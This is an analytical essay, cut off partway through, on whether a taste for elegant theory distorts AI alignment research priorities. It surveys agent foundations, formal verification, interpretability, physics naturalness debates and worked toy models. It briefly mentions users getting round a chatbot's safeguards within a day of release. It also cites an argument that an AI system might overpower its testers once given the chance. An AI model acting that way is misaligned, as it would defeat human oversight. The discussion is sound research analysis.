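# Does a taste for elegant formal explanation distort alignment research priorities?

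## What the question asks and what would count as distortion

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it, and they have split their effort among lines of research, or agendas, each with its own problem, methods and account of how success would reduce risk. Nobody can yet check those accounts against a solved case, so choosing between agendas takes a good deal of judgement. Some critics suspect that these choices depend heavily on taste. They think researchers favour clean theories, proofs and complete accounts of neural networks because they find them satisfying, and that students, jobs and grants then go to that work.

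A tilt of this kind could last a long time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that how a discipline draws its boundaries affects what its members read, whom they work with and which research they take seriously.

### The main kinds of agenda

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and rational choice are, independent of any particular AI system. Its best-known programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that extensive testing plus a gut feeling cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. People would also need a formal understanding, consisting of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and a precise reason to expect this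 practical system to solve it. Researchers could start work on the statement at once, although the reason has to wait until the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and reason backwards from the ends. No machine can build the full tree, but the idea makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

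Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a written specification. Soares and Fallenstein called it crucial for very reliable programs but left it out of their agenda, mainly because an active community was already working on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for advanced AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They object that testing can miss serious failures. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed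 safety by design" among its research areas.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. It aims to give a causal account of how the network gets from input to output, whereas older methods might show which parts of an input most affected the output. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the most demanding version in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where the goal is "to fully understand how neural networks work". Other researchers have moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability and settle for partial understanding that helps with the task at hand.

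Few people praise prosaic alignment research for its beauty. It tries to align AI systems built with methods like today's, on the assumption that advanced AI will come from such methods. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, traces much of the approach to Paul Christiano, who wrote about artificial general intelligence that arrives without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Typical products are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

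These agendas overlap. Ngo, for example, is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people will build without a theory of intelligence.

### Three things called formal or complete explanation

Theorems, proofs and full accounts of networks are different things, and what makes one elegant may be missing from the others, although critics of formal work often speak of them as one temptation.

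Elegance here means brevity combined with generality. This is close to the sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, where the word refers to the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles. Ray Solomonoff's induction problem, from 1964, is an example. An agent receives one bit at a time from an environment and has to predict the next. The environment may be any computable process, simpler processes get more weight, and the agent's score depends on its predictions. That is nearly the whole definition, and it covers every computable world. But the agent is idealised. It sits outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside it, and Soares and Fallenstein list repairing that mismatch as an open problem. A theorem about an idealised agent can be correct and beautiful and still imply nothing about any existing machine.

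A proof that a system meets a specification does concern a particular machine. The proof may be thousands of lines that only a computer will ever read. Its appeal lies in its certainty, a short specification that covers a great deal, and the way large guarantees can be built from small ones. The *Singapore Consensus* describes research on building systems out of verified components from the hardware up. But the proof takes a world model as a premise, and if that model leaves out some route to harm, the harm can still occur even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues know this, and their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. They also concede that a rule such as "never act in a way that may harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation, both hard to supply.

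A full account of what a network computes is an empirical claim about an existing object. Researchers commonly explain one behaviour at a time by finding a circuit, a subset C of the components of the model M. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three standard requirements for a circuit. It should be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. It should be complete, meaning that deleting any set K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the model leaves them with similar performance F, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. It should also be minimal, containing only components that the task needs.

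An elegant explanation here is one that is both complete and economical, and these two aims conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers cannot always satisfy all three demands at once. The entire network is a complete explanation of itself, but a useless one. In Gao's comparison, a 2022 circuit for one simple language behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen much smaller parts. But Gao's team got them by training new networks with sparse connections, so some of the neatness comes from those networks and may not carry over to ordinary ones.

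Even within a single agenda, a preference for simple explanations can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes elegance from parsimony, which counts the kinds of thing a theory says exist, and notes that the two usually conflict. Astronomers kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple by postulating an unseen planet, Neptune. A similar conflict arises in interpretability with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of features from a large dictionary. They are usually scored on how few features they use at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that scoring them by total description length instead fixed a known fault, in which one feature splits needlessly into several. Both scores reward simplicity but favour different explanations. In the debate about alignment, "elegance" covers brevity, unity, generality and completeness, and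 critics who say that researchers overvalue it ought to say which they mean.

### Motive, evidence and promise

Taste can motivate someone to keep working, or it can serve as evidence that makes a theory seem true. An early contributor to agent foundations describes an unusually pure case of the first in a comment on Ngo's earlier post *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026). The commenter sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are developing now, calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", and leaves others to judge whether it deserves funding. This involves no mistake of reasoning, but if too many people felt the same way, alignment research could still have too few people working on other problems.

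Treating taste as evidence is a different matter. According to *Aesthetics in Science*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, string theorists often defend their theory on aesthetic grounds in the absence of empirical support. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects in *Ockham's Razor* (2026) that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this does not show why simplicity should bear on truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction within interpretability between explanatory values, the properties researchers prize, and explanatory virtues, the properties that reliably indicate truth. They count simplicity as a virtue but admit that interpretability has no agreed measure of it.

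Sober's point is harder to apply to funding, however, because choosing an agenda differs from believing a theory. It can be rational to adopt a simple theory as a working theory without thinking it the likeliest to be true, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia also makes. Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, discusses what philosophers call promise reasons, such as that a theory is testable, suggests new experiments, or comes with useful tools for thinking. These are reasons to work on the theory, and they are distinct from evidence for it. A short theory with sharp consequences may be worth a year of someone's time because it would fail quickly if it were false. A funder could reasonably back such an agenda while giving it only a one in ten chance. So even if beauty is no evidence of truth, that doesn't settle how to allocate people and money.

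### A test for distortion

A taste for elegant formal explanation distorts research priorities when it shifts people or money away from what people would choose on the same evidence without that taste. Anyone who alleges such distortion has to show three things.

1. The preference exists: alignment researchers or their funders do favour elegant explanations.
2. It moves people or money. Somebody may admire proofs and spend a whole career on human feedback.
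3. The move lowers expected value compared with the choice that the same evidence would otherwise support.

Surveys and interviews can provide evidence of the preference, and records of grants and jobs can do the same for the movement, although records alone don't show whether taste or something else caused it. The loss is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the agendas were worth given what people knew when they chose. An agenda that later failed may have been a good bet at the time. A distaste for theory would also be a distortion if it drove people away from a good theoretical agenda.

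An invented example shows how the third condition works. Suppose a funder gives every agenda the score

score = V + λE

where V is the estimated value of the agenda, E is its elegance, and λ is the weight the funder places on elegance. Agenda A has value 5 and elegance 1. Agenda B has value 4 and elegance 3. With λ = 0 the funder picks A, by 5 to 4. A's score is 5 + λ and B's is 4 + 3λ, so the two tie at λ = 0.5 and B wins at any higher weight. At λ = 1 the scores are 6 and 7. If the value estimates are right as they stand, a funder with λ = 1 has given up one unit of value for the sake of beauty, and that is distortion.

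But the estimates may leave something out. Suppose that, among past agendas with equal estimates, the more elegant ones did better, by an average of β units of value for each point of elegance. The best forecast of an agenda's value is then V + βE, and the correct weight on elegance is β. With β = 0.8, A is worth 5.8 and B is worth 6.4, so switching to B is correct and a funder who ignores elegance loses 0.6. With β = 0.2, the forecasts are 5.2 and 4.6, and a funder who switches to B loses 0.6. A somewhat inflated weight may do no harm. With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the funder overrates elegance but still picks A. The funder chooses wrongly only when λ and β fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

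Real cases have two complications. Reviewers may already have raised their estimate of B because its theory looked neat, in which case adding λE counts that neatness twice. A researcher's motivation can also change how much B is worth. If a researcher who loves B gets 30 per cent more done on it than the estimate assumed, B is worth 5.2 when that person works on it, and it beats A even if λ is zero.

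In one area of statistics, the right weight for simplicity is known. Sober's example is a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for estimating how well a model will predict new data. In its usual form, the formula takes the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the existing data, and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. Akaike proved that this estimate is unbiased under stated assumptions, so the penalty for complexity comes from the mathematics rather than from taste. Research agendas have no such formula. In an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, Sober (1998) calls the general question of how much simplicity should count against other considerations the weighting problem. Sober has also argued, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, that any case for parsimony rests on facts about the particular subject. If that is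 right, a high β in physics is weak evidence about β in alignment, and the histories of fields closer to neural networks should count for more.

The dispute about alignment is in effect about these quantities. Critics of elegance hold that researchers give it more weight than its record justifies, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) is sceptical of mathematical proof as a route to alignment because progress in deep learning has been empirical. Defenders of compact theory, a short set of principles from which much of a domain's behaviour follows, answer that alignment needs such a theory and that elegance is a fair sign of having found one. Others think that the appeal of easy, publishable and prestigious work distorts priorities more than a taste for elegance does. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), likens the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under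 a streetlight because that is where the light is.

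## The case that a taste for elegance misleads research

Critics of elegance usually start with particle physics. For about forty years, theorists in the field shared a strong sense of what a good theory looks like, and experimenters eventually built a machine that could test some of the expectations this produced. The best-known account is *Lost in Math* (2018), a book by the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. In his review *Lost in Math?* (2019), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield summarises the book's thesis as the claim that physics took several wrong turns, including supersymmetry and naturalness, all motivated by the pursuit of mathematical beauty.

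### Naturalness and supersymmetry

Naturalness is the expectation that the unitless numbers in a fundamental theory should be neither very large nor very small unless something explains why. The Higgs boson violates this expectation. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, quantum effects push the Higgs mass up to about 10¹⁴ times the observed value. Theorists can subtract a second term to get the observed mass, but the two numbers then have to agree in their first fourteen digits and differ in the fifteenth. Nothing forbids this, but it looks like an absurd coincidence, and physicists call it fine-tuning.

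Supersymmetry gives every known particle a partner, and the partners' contributions cancel most of the excess without any tuning. This works only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs, so many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find them. Experimenters there found the Higgs in 2012 but have found no partners. Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, describe rising mass limits and growing frustration.

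Hossenfelder's more technical argument, in *Screams for Explanation* (2018), is that nobody ever defined the coincidence properly. Calling a number unlikely requires a probability distribution over the values it might have had, and physicists have only one set of laws to observe. They tend to assume a distribution about 1 wide, often without saying so, and then conclude that numbers near 1 are typical. If they had assumed a width of 10⁻¹⁴, they would have concluded that differences of 10⁻¹⁴ are typical. This makes naturalness an aesthetic criterion, and Hossenfelder thinks its record is poor, with one successful prediction (the charm quark) and at least three failures. Physicists commissioned dozens of searches for dark matter particles, axions and decaying protons partly because of naturalness arguments, and Hossenfelder puts the investment in the billions of dollars.

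*Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (Grinbaum, 2009) quotes physicists who described naturalness as an "aesthetic criterion" and an "aesthetic choice". A contribution to *Particle Theory and Theoretical Cosmology* (2025), a volume for the physicist Paul Frampton's eightieth birthday, concludes that particle physicists spent about fifty years on something that was never a problem, a harsher verdict than most.

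Others reject this account. Savas Dimopoulos, who helped construct the supersymmetric version of the Standard Model in 1981, insists that naturalness was "not merely an aesthetic preference". If very heavy particles exist, Dimopoulos (2026) explains in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, they affect the Higgs mass, and no change in the method of calculation removes the effect. Supersymmetry also had some evidence behind it. In 1991 theorists used new precision measurements to extrapolate the strengths of three forces across roughly fourteen orders of magnitude in energy. The three strengths met to within a few per cent if the theorists assumed supersymmetry, but otherwise missed by far more than the experimental error. Dimopoulos recalls that it was very tempting to read this as confirmation, and says that many physicists did.

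A statistical defence takes on the claim that the probabilities are meaningless. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, replies that they describe what a scientist doesn't know, and that nobody has to imagine nature drawing its constants at random. The calculation compares two toy theories of the Z boson, whose mass M is about 100 GeV. The first has one unknown parameter μ and predicts M² = μ². The second adds a huge quantum correction, with Λ = 10¹⁸ GeV, and predicts M² = Λ² − μ². Somebody who starts out equally ignorant of the scale of μ under both theories should, on seeing the measured mass, multiply the odds on the second theory by

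B = M² / (Λ² − M²) ≈ (10² / 10¹⁸)² = 10⁻³².

The second theory fits the measurement only if μ falls in a tiny range, so that measurement had almost no probability under it in advance. The penalty for fine-tuning follows from the ordinary rules of inference, which contain no term for beauty. Fowlie concedes that someone might have considered natural theories 10³² times less plausible to begin with, which would cancel the factor.

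This reply seems right on the narrow point, since ignorance is enough to define the probabilities. But a preference for natural theories, other things equal, doesn't imply that new particles are within reach of a particular collider. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) calls the expectation of supersymmetry at the LHC more a hope than a theorem. Physicists had in effect asked at what superpartner mass the fine-tuning would start to make them uncomfortable, and the answer was about 1 TeV. If they had asked at what mass it would become indefensible, the answer might have been a thousand times higher. Taste therefore played a part when theorists turned a general principle into a forecast.

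Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics, defends beauty more broadly. In *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, Wilczek (2018) points out that symmetry helped physicists discover the Standard Model and that the slow progress since then is largely the natural result of that success. He thinks Hossenfelder's real target is self-satisfaction. Butterfield adds that most physicists treat beauty as a fallible guide and are less naive about it than Hossenfelder's book suggests.

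The physics case fits the first two of the three conditions for distortion well. Theorists preferred elegant theories, and that preference helped to direct large sums of money, though experimenters had their own motives. The third condition, that research lost something as a result, is harder to show. Supersymmetry made predictions that a collider could refute, and a physicist in 1991 had respectable reasons to pursue it. A search that finds nothing may still have been worth doing. The critics have better evidence that physicists were overconfident than that they should have spent the money elsewhere.

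### How a community learns its taste

In his 1996 book *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, the philosopher James McAllister offered an explanation, which he called "aesthetic induction", for why so many able people could have shared an unreliable taste. Scientists give more weight to a feature, such as symmetry or a visual model, the more successful the theories with that feature have been, and over time they come to find it beautiful. On this account, taste reflects what worked in the past, so it is a sensible guide as long as new problems resemble old ones.

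Researchers' taste can lag behind a change in the kind of theory that succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a field remembers 20 successful theories, 16 of them symmetrical, and that its members' taste for symmetry matches that 80 per cent share. The field then moves to a new domain where only one successful theory in five is symmetrical. After 10 new successes, 18 of the 30 remembered theories are symmetrical, or 60 per cent. The share falls to half only after 20 new successes. The delay will be longer if researchers' taste steers them away from the asymmetrical theories that would have corrected it.

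Hossenfelder put McAllister's view to Wilczek and to Steven Weinberg, another Nobel laureate, and Butterfield reports that both were sympathetic. An older case also fits McAllister's view. The astronomer Tycho Brahe rejected the idea that the Earth circles the Sun because the stars would then have to be too far away for anyone to notice their apparent shifts, and he thought such distances violated "decent proportion". His sense of proportion was reasonable for planets, but the nearest star is about 30,000 times more distant than they are.

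In a passage that Fowlie quotes, Francis Crick, who moved from physics to biology, calls simplicity a useful tool in the physical sciences but a dangerous one in biology, where physicists tend to build models that are "too neat, too powerful, and too clean". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has made a comparable argument against mechanistic interpretability. Fowlie defends naturalness but gives a worked example that lends Crick some support. Four measurements of a falling object favour a simple law over one with an extra term by about 120 to 1 if the extra term could plausibly have been large. If people already know that the term must be tiny, the same data favour neither law, so how much simplicity should count depends on what people know about the subject.

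The past successes from which a research community learns may also be a skewed sample. The philosopher Michael Stuart, in *The Future Won't Be Pretty*, describes a quantum physics group that tried for several weeks to design an experiment and failed. The group then wrote a program, MELVIN, that found a working design by combining laboratory components at random and testing the results. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who uses similar methods, told Stuart that people find elegant solutions fairly easily but have more trouble discovering arcane ones. In one of Steinberg's cases, a computer-designed control pulse looked like a messier version of the human-designed one but performed better in simulation, and nobody knew why. If this holds for theories as well as experiments, past successes look elegant partly because elegant ideas were the ones people could find, and a community that relies on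 aesthetic induction would mistake this limit on human search for a feature of the world.

### When the feeling of understanding stops the search

Taste can also affect when people stop checking. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding an explanation gives is a poor sign that the explanation is correct, because hindsight bias and overconfidence can both produce it. In the 2021 essay *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen argued that because nobody can investigate everything, people often treat a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question for long enough. A system of ideas that easily produces a sense of clarity will therefore end inquiry early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything, and the tidy numbers that bureaucracies use.

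Elegant theories can easily give researchers a feeling of insight. In *Beauty in Machine Learning*, the statistician Benjamin Bloem-Reddy draws on psychological research in which people respond more positively to things they can process easily, and simplicity and symmetry are among the features that make processing easier. Bloem-Reddy also quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who suspected that mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when they really mean that it is enlightening. Together, these observations suggest that researchers may mistake the ease of following a compact theory for insight and move on too soon.

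A taste for elegance does less damage in a field where other people will test the theory by experiment anyway. Physicists who felt sure of supersymmetry still had their predictions tested at the LHC. Research on AI systems that don't yet exist has fewer such checks, a point that critics of agent foundations emphasize.

### The 2025 critique of agent foundations

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, published *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. Altair describes reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and finds it hard even to imagine how an experiment would help. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and in Altair's view current AI models don't display the phenomenon that agent foundations studies. But Altair thinks people already have enough experience of agents and only need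 to understand it. The precedent is computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of computation before they had modern computers.

The longest reply came from a self-described outsider to AI safety, whose account the forum now shows only as anonymous. The reply has three main arguments.

The critic argues that people hear only about the abstract mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, because it makes a good story, and so come to believe that elegance predicts usefulness. The critic calls Einstein's remark that he would have felt sorry for God if observation had gone against general relativity a memorable anecdote, and says most of science has never worked that way.

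The critic also complains that mathematics makes claims look better supported than they are. A theorem is certain given its assumptions, and mathematically minded people seem to extend some of that certainty to the claim that the assumptions describe real AI systems. The critic speaks of a "siren-like seduction" and turns Wentworth's streetlight metaphor against the theorists, who may be working on toy models because toy models permit proofs. Humans and current AI systems are both somewhat agentic, so a theory of agency should explain something about them. If it doesn't, the critic sees little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, himself expects those systems to be a mess of kludges with no cleanly separated goal.

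Finally, computation may be a special case. Mathematicians found a simple and exact definition for the intuitive notion of computation, but many other intuitive notions have never received one. The critic quotes Conor Leahy, who doubts that there is anything so definite to find for "metaphilosophy", or perhaps even consciousness. Comparing agency to computation assumes that agency also has a simple and exact definition. The critic also quotes an old exchange in which Richard Ngo granted that people who looked for simple laws did well with planetary motion, then asked how well the same people would predict which start-ups succeed.

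### What the selection effect implies

The point about memory is easiest to judge with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose mathematicians have produced 10,000 elegant structures and 20 of them have proved useful for describing the world. Suppose also that there are 25 celebrated useful theories in all, and that those 20 are among them. Then

P(elegant given useful) = 20 / 25 = 0.8

P(useful given elegant) = 20 / 10,000 = 0.002.

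Only one in 500 elegant theories succeeds, but a student who reads the history of science may conclude that an elegant theory will probably succeed, because 20 of the 25 celebrated theories are elegant.

The critic is right about this, but elegance may still be a sign that a structure will succeed. Whether it is depends on how often inelegant structures succeed, which can't be worked out from the two figures above. Five of the celebrated theories are inelegant, but we would also need to know how many inelegant candidates there were.

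| Inelegant candidates | P(useful given inelegant) | What elegance does to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | cuts it to two fifths |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | nothing |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | multiplies it by 40 |

In the last row, elegance is strong evidence, yet an elegant structure still fails 499 times in 500. Nobody has counted the real candidates, so we can't conclude from the celebrated cases that elegance deserves much weight, or from the selection effect that it deserves none.

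Researchers also don't pick structures at random. Suppose a check against known facts keeps all 20 useful structures and removes 99 per cent of the useless ones. About 120 remain, and the chance that any one of them is useful rises from one in 500 to one in six. Altair and the critic disagree mostly about what can provide such a check. Altair thinks ordinary experience of agents, combined with careful argument, is enough, while the critic thinks only experiments can do it.

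### The replies in the thread

A commenter called aysja answered that the vast majority of experiments also end up forgotten, so a low success rate can't by itself rule out a whole approach. That is correct, and it refutes any argument that rests on the 0.002 alone. But the critic had a good reply. Researchers have a reason to drop an idea when an experiment goes against it, whereas a theorem about an irrelevant structure stays true, and its proof doesn't show that the structure is irrelevant.

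The same commenter objected, correctly, that base rates ignore the size of the successes. If exploring a structure takes one unit of effort, odds of one in 500 are worth taking whenever a success is worth more than 500 units, and the theory of computation was surely worth a great many failed attempts. But a funder still needs to estimate what a success in agent foundations would be worth, and the odds of one after filtering.

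In a third reply, aysja listed scientific advances that grew out of thought experiments and first principles: Einstein on simultaneity, Galileo on motion, Szilard on Maxwell's demon, Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, and Turing's machines. The list refutes the critic's more sweeping claims, such as that theory without close experimental feedback almost always fails. It doesn't show that such ideas can go untested for long, because, as the critic replied, scientists accepted most of them only after checking them hard against observation. The list also includes only celebrated successes, so it has the same bias that is under discussion.

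Altair objected that "experiments" had never meant all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to apply a theory once there is one that makes strong claims. After more than three years no such theory existed, and Altair would not be surprised to need a few more years. This answers the charge of indifference to the world, and an unfinished theory can hardly fail a test, but outsiders have no way to tell whether the work is on course until the theory is ready. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the situation to Hossenfelder's complaint about string theory and asked for predictions about current systems. Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without further training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution. Wyeth reported that they apparently do, but called the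 support for the wider theory very loose.

Comments in the thread weakened the comparison with computing. Altair had written that Turing developed computability theory so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair admitted not being very confident in the claim. In the corrected history, computability theory is pure mathematics that later turned out to be enormously useful, so it is one of the stories the critic says people remember too well.

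Mateusz Bagiński at first doubted that theorists could do without experiments, but found the comparison persuasive enough to take the possibility seriously. Bagiński also pointed out that agency might equally resemble the subject matter of complex systems research, where people can prove some neat things and have to simulate or observe the rest. In that field, researchers often notice a surprising regularity in the data first and work out the mathematics later. Bagiński treats the choice between the two comparisons as an open empirical question, which neither Altair nor the critic quite does. The critic had quoted Ngo's old scepticism at length, but Ngo later joined the thread to report a dramatic change of position. Ngo now thinks that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

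## The case for seeking a compact theory

Researchers who work on formal agendas want conclusions that hold for AI systems nobody has built yet, and concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem exactly. They doubt that experiments on today's systems can supply either. They seldom give beauty as a reason for working formally.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that experimenters can safely study a future AI system only where it has no real chance to overpower anyone. If it later gets such a chance, it will be in a situation that no experiment has covered. The essay compares this with making Bob the pretend dictator of a town before handing him the country. Bob may behave well while his neighbours can still beat him up, but that is weak evidence about what he will do with an army. To predict how he would act as a real dictator from how he acted as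 a pretend one, people would need a theory of how he thinks, and it would have to be right the first time they relied on it.

The essay predicts that a detailed look inside a language model would reveal "an incredible mess", so it doesn't assume that minds are tidy. It also warns that a compact theory can fail badly outside the conditions it was tested in. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

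One commenter objected that people usually learn to control a machine by building it. In the commenter's account, the Wright brothers started from published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data while improving their gliders. Once they had a good enough glider to work on, they solved the steering problem quickly. The objection is fair if weaker AI systems resemble dangerous ones closely enough for people to learn control from them, which the essay denies.

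Ordinary safety engineering also needs clear concepts. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the parts they control and the environment. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then state the conditions in which the system must be safe. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system faces the questions that agent foundations researchers study. For example, an AI agent that writes programs, hires people and starts copies of itself won't stay inside the boundary the engineer drew, and the engineer can't redraw it without some idea of what counts as the agent.

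### Agent foundations and cooperation by proof

MIRI's programme dealt with questions such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, how it can trust a successor smarter than itself, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it. One of the best-known results, Löbian cooperation, concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

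Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a difference of one comma would prevent cooperation. It could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other will run forever.

A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

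A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Write □P for "P has a proof", and let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This follows from the source code, so the formal system that the programs use can prove □C → C. Löb showed that any system that can prove □C → C can also prove C.

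1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then C", or S ↔ (□S → C). Kurt Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences makes this possible.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system proves □S → C, because that is what S amounts to.
3. The system can also check the proof of S, so it proves □S. Together with □S → C, this gives a proof of C.
4. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □C.
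5. It already proves □C → C, so it proves □S → C.
6. But □S → C is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
7. Since S has a proof, the system proves □S, and with □S → C it proves C.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation (unless the formal system is inconsistent), so it defects too. The idealised FairBot searches through all possible proofs, which no real program can do, but the result still holds for a limited search if the limit is high enough.

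The theorem shows that mutual transparency can replace trust in an idealised case. No experiment could have established this result, because it covers any two programs of the right form, including ones written in different languages by people who have never met. Its weakness is that it assumes a program can prove facts about its opponent's behaviour, which nobody knows how to do for a large neural network. FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it would score higher by defecting.

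MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024. Others have continued the research, including Altair, who does not yet have a theory ready to test. Prosaic alignment had become more or less the standard way of thinking by November 2026, when Morgan S's *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026) looked back at Christiano's decade-old essay.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wants a theory of agents that learn from experience and have limited computing power. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the theory should eventually let people analyse how unaligned AI agents might cause harm, and prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy, explains the reason for wanting this precision by saying that anyone can discuss what it means to have goals, but people can't settle the question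 while it stays vague.

Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it collected than it could have guaranteed itself if it had understood its environment from the start. Theorems that put limits on regret often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. This is implausible in the real world, where the environment is far more complicated than the agent and contains other agents.

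Kosoy responded by developing infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified and give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The agent judges each action by the worst case in that range. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the idea to repeated choices of which arm to pull on a bandit, a slot machine with several arms.

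In an invented example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability that may move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 from one round to the next, and arm B's probability stays between 0.5 and 0.6. Nobody knows what determines the movement. Arm A guarantees an average reward of only 0.4 and arm B guarantees 0.5, so an agent that wants the best guarantee should choose B. Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is a total reward of 500, and an agent that collects 480 has a regret of 20. The problem is hard because the agent doesn't know the ranges at the start and has to learn them. Kosoy gives an algorithm for this and proves upper bounds on its regret, as well as lower bounds.

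The guarantee holds however the probabilities vary within their ranges, even if an intelligent opponent controls them. Kosoy wants this sort of conclusion about AI systems because it doesn't depend on foreseeing what else will be in the environment. But an agent that always plans for the worst may do badly when conditions are more favorable, and the guarantee no longer holds if a range is wrong.

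Work on the agenda continued in 2026. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines whether a computer could do such calculations in a reasonable time. The group is tiny, though, and Kosoy's attempt to crowdfund a third researcher raised nothing. It has a candidate method for alignment, physicalist superimitation, in which an AI system would work out which agents in its model of the world are its users, infer their goals and pursue those goals. Regret bounds for slot machines are still far from a proof that this would work.

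### The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies the kinds of neural networks that companies train. Paul Christiano, who did much to shape prosaic alignment, recently returned to lead ARC. A complete proof about a large network's behaviour looks hopeless, and tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. ARC wants something in between, an estimate that follows from the network's structure and that people can revise as they notice more of that structure.

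ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. Its basic rule is the presumption of independence, under which you treat two things as unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, we would expect about 1,000,000 × 0.0785², or 6,162 pairs.

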